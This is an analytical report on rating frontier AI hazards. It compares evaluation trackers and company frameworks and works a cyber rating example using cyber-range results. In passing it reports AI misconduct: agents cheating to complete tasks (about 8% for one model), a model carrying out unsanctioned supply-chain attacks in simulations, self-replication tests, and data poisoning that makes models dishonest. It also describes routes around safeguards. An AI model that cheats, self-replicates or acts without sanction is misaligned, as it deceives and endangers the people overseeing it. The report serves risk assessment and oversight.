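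Gray Swan's tracker avoids some of these problems by reporting each result separately. The company tests every new release and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. Its safeguard figures give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, so they look reassuringly small. For chemical-weapons requests, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 25% for Astra and 69% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can block their accounts. Still, a rating based on single attempts would understate the threat from an attacker who keeps trying.

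The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, instead gives each model a single score. Its Risk Index, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, has the same name as Concordia's but uses a different method. It averages a model's results on six tests of high-risk behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. All models take the same tests, so the ranking is a fair comparison on those tests. But an average can hide one very bad result. A model that scores 90 on one test and 10 on the other five averages about 23, the same as a model that scores 23 on all six. The two models should not get the same rating if the 90 is for help with biological weapons.

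### Shanghai's green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, uses a method it developed with Concordia to sort models into three zones, which resemble the levels of a natural-hazard scale. The lab first defines red lines, which are outcomes that society should not accept. It then works out concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and uses them as early warnings, or yellow lines.

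A scenario combines the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the threat possible. For example, the danger from a model that can plan a cyberattack depends on whether it can reach real networks and whether a criminal group is directing it or it acts on its own. The method therefore accounts for deployment, at least in outline, although it doesn't count users.

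| Zone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Stronger protections and controlled deployment |
| Red | Unacceptable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both until protections are adequate |

The laboratory assigns zones separately for each type of risk, so a model can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion. In its first results, from July 2025, no model had crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. That is weaker than finding that they did, but it can justify adding protections.

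The laboratory's 2026 update added harder tests, including 17 complex cyberattack scenarios in realistic networks. The laboratory found that recent reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier generations. In another experiment, contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. The laboratory also studied how agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and how they behave in online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

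These experiments show ways a model could become more dangerous after a rater has assigned it a zone. A company might fine-tune a green-zone model on bad data, or an agent might acquire new tools in its second month of use. The zone assigned at release would then be out of date, even though the developer had released nothing new. To keep its ratings current, as avalanche services do, an AI rater would have to retest models while they are in use.

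Three zones are also rather few. Yellow runs from the first early warning to just short of an unacceptable outcome, so a model could become much more dangerous without leaving it. The laboratory can only recommend the response to a red rating, so an American developer would have no obligation to suspend anything if the Shanghai laboratory rated its model red.

### What the UK AI Security Institute tracks

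The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of results but assigns no risk levels. It tracks how well models perform in cyber security, chemistry and biology, how well they can act autonomously, and how well their safeguards work.

The institute often measures models' abilities against human experience. In early 2024 the models it tested completed about a tenth of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. This is more informative than a test score alone, because a security manager knows roughly what an apprentice can do. Human experience would also be a good basis for rating levels. Level 2 might begin where a model works as well as an apprentice, and level 4 where it matches an expert with ten years of experience.

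The institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak that works on almost any harmful request. They found one for every system they tested, but for biological misuse the time rose from minutes for one model to several hours for another released six months later. By this measure safeguards improved, though a yes-or-no test would have shown no change.

The institute also uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with later ones, such as copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them.

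In a task like this, a rating based on the average score can overstate a model's chance of completing the task and respond too little to improvement at the weakest stage. Suppose a model succeeds at four necessary stages 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its average is 55%, but if the stages are independent, it would complete all four only about 4% of the time. If its success at the last stage rose from 20% to 80%, the average would rise to 70%, while the chance of completing the whole task would quadruple to about 17%.

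The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. The tests take place in simplified environments, without defenders who notice a strange payment or shut down a stolen account. Most tests of dangerous capabilities have the same limitation, although the institute's newer cyber exercises are much closer to real company networks.

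The trends report shows the direction and speed of change, which a level on its own does not. Two technologies could both be at level 3, though one has been there for years and the other was at level 2 six months ago. A hospital deciding when to replace its security software would want to know which it faced. But the institute leaves readers to decide whether half of all apprentice-level tasks is a lot, and a hospital administrator is poorly placed to judge that.

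### Grades for companies and lists of incidents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes school-style grades for AI companies. Its third AI Safety Index, released in December 2025, covered eight companies, and the July 2026 edition covered nine. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators in six categories, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. They relied mostly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer.

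The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their conduct. No company got better than a C- for "existential safety", which covers their preparations for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, and most got a D or worse. The index also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier promises.

A low grade for conduct is a good reason to distrust a company with its next model, but a poor guide to the danger from its current one. A careful company can build a very dangerous model, and a careless one can build a model too weak to do much damage. For example, DeepSeek ignored the survey, but Concordia found its latest model less capable of causing harm than the leading ones. OpenAI answered the survey, but by its own assessment it has the more dangerous model in cyber security.

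The method also favours openness, so a company that does good safety work but publishes little of it will probably get a worse grade than it deserves. That may be intentional, since outsiders can't rely on work they can't see. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks. That history is a reason to look at how the reviewers reached their grades, but readers can check the main findings about weakened promises against the companies' own published policies.

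Incident databases record harm that has already happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which went public in 2020 and was inspired by aviation's accident databases. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. It separates "incidents", in which an AI system led to harm, from "hazards", in which one plausibly could have. Hazards include near misses.

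These records are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but counting them is a poor way to measure danger. The number of entries depends on both how many incidents happen and what share are reported. If there are 100 incidents in one year and the press covers 20% of them, the database gains 20 entries. If there are 90 the next year and the press covers 40%, it gains 36. New entries rise by 80% even though incidents fall by 10%.

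The worst risks hardly appear in incident databases. A count of past incidents gives no warning of a new kind of attack until someone has carried it out, just as an avalanche service that only counted burials would miss a dangerous slope until it buried someone. Incident records are more useful for frequent, less severe harms such as deepfake fraud, where they could help check whether higher hazard ratings go with more harm.

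### Anthropic's safety levels

Developers have more information about their models than any outside rater, and they can act on a risk level directly. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, the Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

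Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modelled them on biosafety levels, which set how strictly laboratories must contain the dangerous germs they handle. An AI Safety Level similarly came to mean a set of protections that a model needs once it has certain abilities. Level 2 covered ordinary models. Level 3 required better protection against theft of the model and stronger safeguards against its misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

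In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this level, but could no longer rule out that it did. As this decision shows, one advantage of levels with fixed consequences is that a company can act before determining exactly how dangerous a model is.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, puts less weight on the levels and more on regular risk reports, in which the company explains its reasoning at length. These reports can cover more than a level can. The August 2026 report discussed an unreleased model and new concerns about alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outside raters who test only released models would miss an unreleased one, even if the company's staff were already using it.

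But a long report is harder for the public to use, and it gives a company more freedom to decide what follows from it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One argument for this is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But it means the public can no longer infer from a model's level what the company will do.

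### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

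In cyber security, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because somebody could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company.

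In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber security, which also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute considers the rating supported by a December test in which both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI released both models, so a Critical rating does not prevent release, and the public has to rely on the company's judgement that its safeguards are strong enough.

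OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do without its safeguards, whereas Concordia's Risk Index lowers a model's risk score to account for them. Risk analysts call the danger before safeguards "inherent" and the danger that remains "residual". In the simple formula, a model with a capability score of 95 and a safety score of 95 has a risk score of less than 5. OpenAI could rate that model Critical while an index like Concordia's ranked it among the safest, and both ratings could be correct.

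A government deciding how well a company should protect its models from theft needs to know their inherent danger, because a thief may be able to remove the safeguards. A hospital estimating how many attacks to expect this month cares more about the residual danger. Neither figure is enough on its own, because low residual danger can come from weak capabilities or strong safeguards, and a single new jailbreak would undo it only in the second case.

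*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a change in how developers argue that their models are safe. They used to argue mainly that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but as the models improve, the argument depends increasingly on safeguards. The essay lists three dangers that company frameworks prepare for: misuse through the company's own service, misalignment, and theft of the model. It says safeguards against misuse will probably improve somewhat, but presents theft as a greater concern. If rivals can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't slow down for safety without risking its lead. The essay calls for security that could withstand the most capable governments. Neither jailbreak tests nor capability tests measure that kind of security, so a rating based only on them would miss an important part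 of the safeguard gap.

### How much do the company frameworks commit to?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries with decades of experience. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of 18%.

These percentages show how much of a demanding checklist a company's published framework covers, not how safe the company is. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. But a typical company could raise its score from 18% to 54% just by copying what others already do.

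Scores for identifying risks ranged from 7% to 32%. No developer published scores for the probability or severity of the harms it worried about, which makes it hard to compare levels across companies. If one company calls a model "High" and another applies its third safety level, outsiders can't tell which expects more harm.

The study's most serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or determine afterwards whether it kept its word. People can't check a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards at a certain level the way they can check whether a rancher received the three monthly payments due at drought level D3.

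The public also sees only the last stage of a company's assessment. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern about a capability passes through thresholds, tests, safeguard design and internal review before the company discloses part of it. Companies have some good reasons to withhold material, such as not helping attackers. But they also decide which of their own results to publish, and a high rating can drive away customers or delay a product, a conflict of interest that avalanche forecasters don't have.

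### The measures side by side

The measures with the clearest consequences come from the companies that have the most to lose from a high level. Most independent measures have no fixed consequences. The biggest gap is that no measure adjusts its level for the number of people and systems that use a model, although several consider how the developer makes it available.

| Measure | What it rates | How often | Does deployment count? | Do safeguards count? | What follows from a level |
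|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index, Concordia AI | Models, in four fields | Several reports a year | No | Yes, they lower the index | Nothing fixed |
| Zones, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Models, for each type of risk | Reports in 2025 and 2026 | Partly, through scenarios | Yes, in the response | Recommended monitoring, controls or suspension |
| Trends report, UK AI Security Institute | Abilities and safeguards, with no levels | First report covers two years | No | Yes, separately | Nothing fixed |
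| Hazard tracker, Gray Swan | Models, test by test | With each new release | No | Yes, separately | Nothing fixed |
| Risk Index, CAIS | Models, on six kinds of behaviour | As it tests models | No | Partly, through behaviour | A place in a ranking |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Companies' conduct | About twice a year | No | Yes, as company practice | Public pressure |
| Incident databases | Reported past events | Continuously | Only through the harm | Only through the harm | Nothing fixed |
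| Safety levels, Anthropic | Protection its own models need | When a model's abilities require it | Partly | Yes, they define the level | Stronger security and safeguards |
| High and Critical, OpenAI | Abilities of its own models, in three fields | With major new models | No | No, OpenAI assesses them separately | Safeguards before release, and for Critical also during development |

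## How could capability, deployment and safeguard gaps be combined into one rating?

To rate frontier AI on a single scale, a rater needs measures of capability, deployment and safeguard gaps, and a rule for combining them. Capability has the best measures, while those for deployment and safeguards are still poor. Choosing a rule is also hard, because the same two models can tie under one common rule while other common rules rank one or the other as more dangerous.

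### Measuring capability

Capability is the easiest condition to measure, at least for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

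Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers hardened the network and did not plant a way in. The models started without a login on a computer connected to the network and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports median runs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

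The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff or AI defenders responded to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. A rater could fairly conclude that these models can break into a hardened network that nobody is watching, but not that they could get past a bank's security team.

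Other tests support a rating below the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any of the "Elite" ones.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses three criteria for choosing a test: models should not already score close to the maximum, independent groups should have replicated the results, and the test should resemble the harm it is meant to indicate. The paper rejects a popular set of hacking exercises because models already solve about 93% of it. Tests can become too easy quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, but AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. The top of a capability scale therefore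 needs room for models that don't exist yet, or they will exceed it, as fire conditions exceeded the top of Australia's old fire index.

AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete by itself, based on how long a human expert would need. This measure has no fixed maximum. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace it grows almost sixfold in a year. But raters would have to fix how much computing a model may use. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when models could process 100 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) instead of 10 million.

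### Measuring deployment

Who can get access to a model is a more useful measure of deployment than the number of users, because for a cyber rating one ransomware gang matters more than millions of harmless users. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to customers whose identity it has checked, or open it to the public. It can also publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

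*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access, notes that company policies specify what developers must do as capability rises but include little about who may have access to that capability.

Autonomy matters as well, because the same model is more hazardous if it can run commands all night on a company's servers than if it can only answer questions. A rater could count the agents that have permission to send email, spend money or change software, and measure how long they usually work before a person checks on them. Outsiders would depend largely on the companies for these figures.

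In computer security, a severity score can be misleading when it ignores the system around a flaw. A dangerous flaw on a machine that no attacker can reach is a much smaller problem than the same flaw on a public website. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study in which an AI agent reviewed 9,967 cloud security findings rated "HIGH" and changed the grade of 75% of them after checking the system around each one. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the component that had triggered the alert.

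### Measuring the safeguard gap

Deciding how much protection a capability needs is partly a policy judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds and protections for cyber risks can be difficult to set.

Refusal tests are the most common measure of safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new one for common jailbreak techniques. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This helps people choose a model, but it doesn't quite suit a hazard rating, because refusing too many harmless requests makes a model less useful without making it more dangerous.

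The cost of defeating the safeguards is a better measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but defeating the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Costs are also easier to compare than refusal rates. A safeguard that costs $30,000 to defeat would stop some attackers who could afford $300. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

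Besides using jailbreaks, an attacker could get past safeguards by passing an identity check under a false name, taking over a customer's account, bribing an employee or stealing the model. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence an audit would need on these routes, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often attackers evade monitoring. They warn that some of this evidence may not be publicly available.

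### Why the combining rule decides the answer

Suppose a rater scores two models from 1 to 5 on each condition. Model A is extremely capable, but few people can use it and its safeguards are fairly good, so it scores 5 for capability, 2 for deployment and 2 for the safeguard gap. Model B scores 3 on all three.

| Rule | Model A (5, 2, 2) | Model B (3, 3, 3) | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 9 | 9 | Tie |
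| Multiply the scores | 20 | 27 | B |
| Take the highest score | 5 | 3 | A |

Each rule for combining the scores rests on an assumption about how harm happens. Adding them assumes that one condition can make up for another, so that a one-point drop in deployment offsets a one-point rise in capability. Multiplying them assumes that the conditions amplify one another, which is plausible for misuse, because an attacker needs both a capable model and access to it. Taking the highest score assumes that one bad condition is enough to cause harm. That would be sensible if a model might escape its developer's control, because the number of customers it had would then matter little.

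The scores are also only ranks, like avalanche danger levels, so multiplying them as if the levels were evenly spaced can give the wrong order. In the table below, the levels keep their order, but the amounts they represent change.

| Real amounts behind levels 1 to 5 | Product for A | Product for B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 27 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 64 | 64 | Tie |
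| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 40 | 27 | A |

All three sets of amounts fit the same ratings. If a model at capability 5 is ten times as dangerous as one at capability 1, rather than five times, A overtakes B even though their scores stay the same. A rater who multiplies the scores and publishes the results is claiming to know how far apart the levels on each scale are, usually without evidence.

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized such methods more broadly in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Risk matrices are tables that convert ranks for likelihood and severity into a risk level. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can put very different risks in the same cell, and can even give a smaller risk a higher level than a larger one.

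A risk matrix can give the higher rating to the hazard with the smaller expected loss. For example, a simple matrix divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 million. A hazard below both cut-offs is rated low, and a hazard above one of them is rated medium. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is therefore rated low and a 65% chance of losing $10 million is rated medium, although the expected loss is $14 million in the first case and only $6.5 million in the second.

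Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when more likely hazards tend to be less severe. This is a particular concern for AI because companies may restrict their most capable models most tightly. High capability would then tend to go with narrow deployment, and many comparisons would resemble the one between A and B.

Adding or multiplying the scores would also count capability twice. The safeguard gap already depends on capability, because a more capable model needs more protection. If a model improves and its safeguards stay the same, both its capability score and its gap score can rise.

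### Deriving levels from expected harm

Estimating the harm itself is one way to avoid arithmetic on ranks. Anterola and colleagues propose this because companies' thresholds are hard to compare. For example, in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the cyber test The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards after classifying the model as High. Mythos Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

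For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Numbers of attacks, probabilities of success and dollar losses are real quantities, so they can be multiplied to estimate harm. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks and network takeovers against large companies each year. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, that 60% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million. That gives 5,000 extra attempts, 3,000 extra successes and $12 billion of extra harm a year.

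The extra harm from ten types of attack adds up to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this by a factor for the type of access. Downloadable weights double the harm, while safety filters cut it to a little over half. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts it to between 0.1% and 9%, depending on the attacker, because a petty criminal is much easier to keep out than a spy agency with a front company.

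Dividing these estimates into bands turns them into levels. In the illustrative bands below, level 1 is less than $0.1 billion a year, level 2 starts at $0.1 billion, and each level after that starts at ten times the one before, so level 5 starts at $100 billion. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about how much harm cybercrime already does, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

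| Who has access | Extra harm per year | Range | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion | 5 (or 4) |
| The public, through the developer | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion | 4 (or 5) |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion | 4 (or 3) |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion | 2 (or 1) |
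| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | 1 |

Levels defined this way have a known spacing, and the bands are wide enough that a large error in the estimate need not change the level. One weakness of the model is that it leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI halved the extra harm from simpler attacks, such as phishing, the total for public access would fall to about $43 billion, which is still level 4. Another weakness is that Anterola and colleagues assume a 60% chance of success against large companies, while a different method in the same paper gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion, which is also level 4.

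The multipliers for access are a more serious problem. The paper states that they are assumptions, not measurements, yet they affect the result far more than the capability tests do. If a model could not complete The Last Ones at all, the estimate for public access would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler attacks. Going from no completions to 6 in 10 therefore adds only 36%, while going from vetted customers to the public multiplies the estimated harm by more than 200. If vetting were a little over three times as leaky as assumed, vetted access would move up to level 3.

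Anterola and colleagues therefore draw only one strong claim from these figures, that public access to such a model could cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. They take the $1 billion from a California law, which applies it to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference point. Their proposed minimum threshold for extra safeguards doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. It applies as soon as a model's rate of completing The Last Ones range is reliably above zero, because no model before 2026 could complete it.

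### Models that nobody has released

An unreleased model can be hazardous because a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause damage while working inside the company. A rule that multiplied capability by the number of customers would still give it a hazard score of zero.

Anterola and colleagues avoid this by adding a term for leaks to their formula instead of multiplying by it, so some exposure remains even if no outsider has permission to use the model. But they then set total exposure for staff-only use at approximately zero, which seems too low for a model worth stealing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals obtain the weights at the start of the year, and a stolen model is as harmful as a downloadable one. The expected harm is then 1% of the downloadable model's $135.8 billion, or about $1.4 billion. That is more than four times their estimate for vetted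 customers, and it would move the staff-only model from level 1 to level 3.

A model can also cause trouble without a malicious user. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI has also published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. A deployment scale should therefore count staff and testers as users and start with them.

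Measuring this is difficult because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. A rating service would need confidential reports from developers, or would have to state that its level covers only the models it knows about.

### A worked cyber rating for December 2026

The following example uses a look-up table, like the European avalanche matrix. Its cut-offs are invented for illustration, and it is not a proposed standard. The inputs are named categories rather than numbers, so they can't be added or multiplied.

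**Capability** is the hardest kind of network that a model can break into in at least half of its attempts, with safeguards off.

- Weak: a small network with poor defences.
- Hardened: a well-protected network, but with nobody responding to alarms.
- Guarded: a well-protected network with active defenders.

A model that can't manage even a weak network gets level 1, whatever its other inputs.

**Access** is staff only, vetted customers or the public. Downloadable models count as public.

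**The safeguard gap** depends on how long a skilled team needs, using the easiest route, to get the model's help with an attack, whether through a jailbreak, a false identity or theft. The example requires safeguards to hold for 10 hours if the model can break into weak networks, 100 hours for hardened networks and 1,000 hours for guarded ones. The gap is small if they hold for the required time, medium if they hold for at least a tenth of that time, and large otherwise.

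| Capability | Safeguard gap | Staff only | Vetted customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak | Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weak | Large | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hardened | Small | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hardened | Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hardened | Large | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guarded | Small | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Guarded | Medium | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guarded | Large | 4 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's capability is "hardened" because it broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Twelve runs are enough for this purpose because, by a standard statistical method, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 74% to 100%, well above half. The model does not qualify as "guarded" because Zero Energy had no active defenders. Access to the model is public.

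The safeguard gap is the weak point because AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards off, so it didn't measure how well they hold. For illustration only, we assume a skilled team would need 30 hours to bypass them. That is more than 10 hours but less than the required 100, so the gap is medium and the level is 4.

Changing one input at a time gives these levels:

| Change | Level |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 |
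| Somebody finds a jailbreak that takes 5 hours | 5 |
| OpenAI improves the safeguards, so that they hold for 150 hours | 3 |
| OpenAI restricts the model to vetted customers | 3 |
| A new test shows that the model can also beat active defenders | 5 |
| The rater discounts the Zero Energy result and rates capability as "weak" | 2 |

The last change has the largest effect because capability determines both which part of the table applies and how much protection is required. Thirty hours is too short for a model that can break into hardened networks, but more than enough for one that can only break into weak ones. This design is reasonable because better models need stronger safeguards, but it means that a dispute about one test result can change the rating substantially. A rater who took the router error in Zero Energy very seriously might publish a 2 where another published a 4. The 4 is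 easier to defend, because even with the error the network was much better protected than The Last Ones.

The level also depends on how many hours the safeguards hold, which nobody outside the company may know. GPT-6.2 Astra could be anywhere from level 3 to level 5, depending on that number. A rating service could publish a second level in brackets, as the avalanche matrix does, or assume the worst until the developer allows an independent test. Assuming the worst would give developers a reason to cooperate, but some of the high levels the public saw would reflect secrecy rather than danger.

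The service could set the level for overall conditions to that of the highest-rated model, because attackers can choose which model to use. FAR.AI makes a similar argument when it calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". Under this rule, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would immediately raise the level to 5, since its safeguards can be removed and its gap would be large. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. A later comparison found a shorter lag, but AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon they will match the big jumps of spring 2026.

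Cox's criticism still partly applies to a look-up table, which can give the same level to very different risks. For example, the table gives level 3 both to a "hardened" model that only staff can use but that is easy to steal, and to one that the public can use with strong safeguards. It isn't obvious that these are equally dangerous. Someone has to justify every cell, but the table makes the assumptions visible, so security experts can dispute them. Raters could ask many experts to fill in the table independently, as Müller and colleagues did for avalanches, and compare the answers with estimates of expected harm where these exist.

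### One overall number or separate ratings?

A single number is easy to report and remember. A government could use it to show whether conditions had become worse, and companies could no longer advertise only their most favourable rating. Combining the ratings may also lose less information than it seems to, because the same general-purpose model can write software, explain biology and act as an agent, so its abilities in different fields may well rise together.

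One argument against a single number is that the harms are measured in different units. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They could convert deaths into dollars, but they avoid it because the conversion is contestable. They also have too little evidence to give any figure for biological harm. Most biology tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and there are no agreed AI tests for turning a pathogen into a weapon or spreading it. For AI that automates AI research, which could contribute to loss of control, they don't estimate harm at all. Instead, they propose a threshold at five times the usual rate of progress, measured over at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the usual rate.

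The conditions also work differently in each field. The cyber table lowers the level when only staff can use a model, which makes sense if the main worry is criminals but less sense for loss of control, since an agent inside the company may have more access to important systems than any customer. Refusal tests don't help much with loss of control either, and a better input would be how often agents break rules during ordinary work. Gray Swan measures something close to this, the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete a task, and puts it at 8% for Gemini 4 Neon.

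Suppose cyber is at level 4, biology at 2 and loss of control at 3. The average is 3, but averaging ranks is no more valid here than it is for avalanche ratings, and a hospital's security team that relied on the average would underestimate the cyber hazard. Taking the highest level gives 4, which matches the hospital's cyber hazard. If biology then rises from 2 to 4, however, the overall level stays at 4, and companies that make DNA to order get no warning that they should screen their customers more carefully.

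Separate ratings for each field are therefore the better basis. Different people have to act in each field, and Concordia AI found that safeguards can improve in one while they stagnate in another. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* likewise proposes levels that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the public needs a headline rating, the service could give the highest of the three levels and its field, for example "4, because of cyberattacks", and publish the other two beside it.

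## How well can specific AI incidents be predicted?

A power company can't tell from a hazard level of 4 whether a particular defence is worth its price, because that depends on the probability and cost of an attack. Forecasters have become good at estimating probabilities for many everyday questions, and AI systems now do it about as well as the best people. Their ability to predict an AI catastrophe is much harder to establish, because forecasters prove their skill on questions that resolve often.

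### What a probability is worth

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cause $100 billion of damage. If the chance of one this year is 2%, the expected loss is $2 billion. A precaution that halves the chance saves $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying at $500 million. If the chance is only 0.2%, the same precaution saves $100 million on average, which is far less than it costs.

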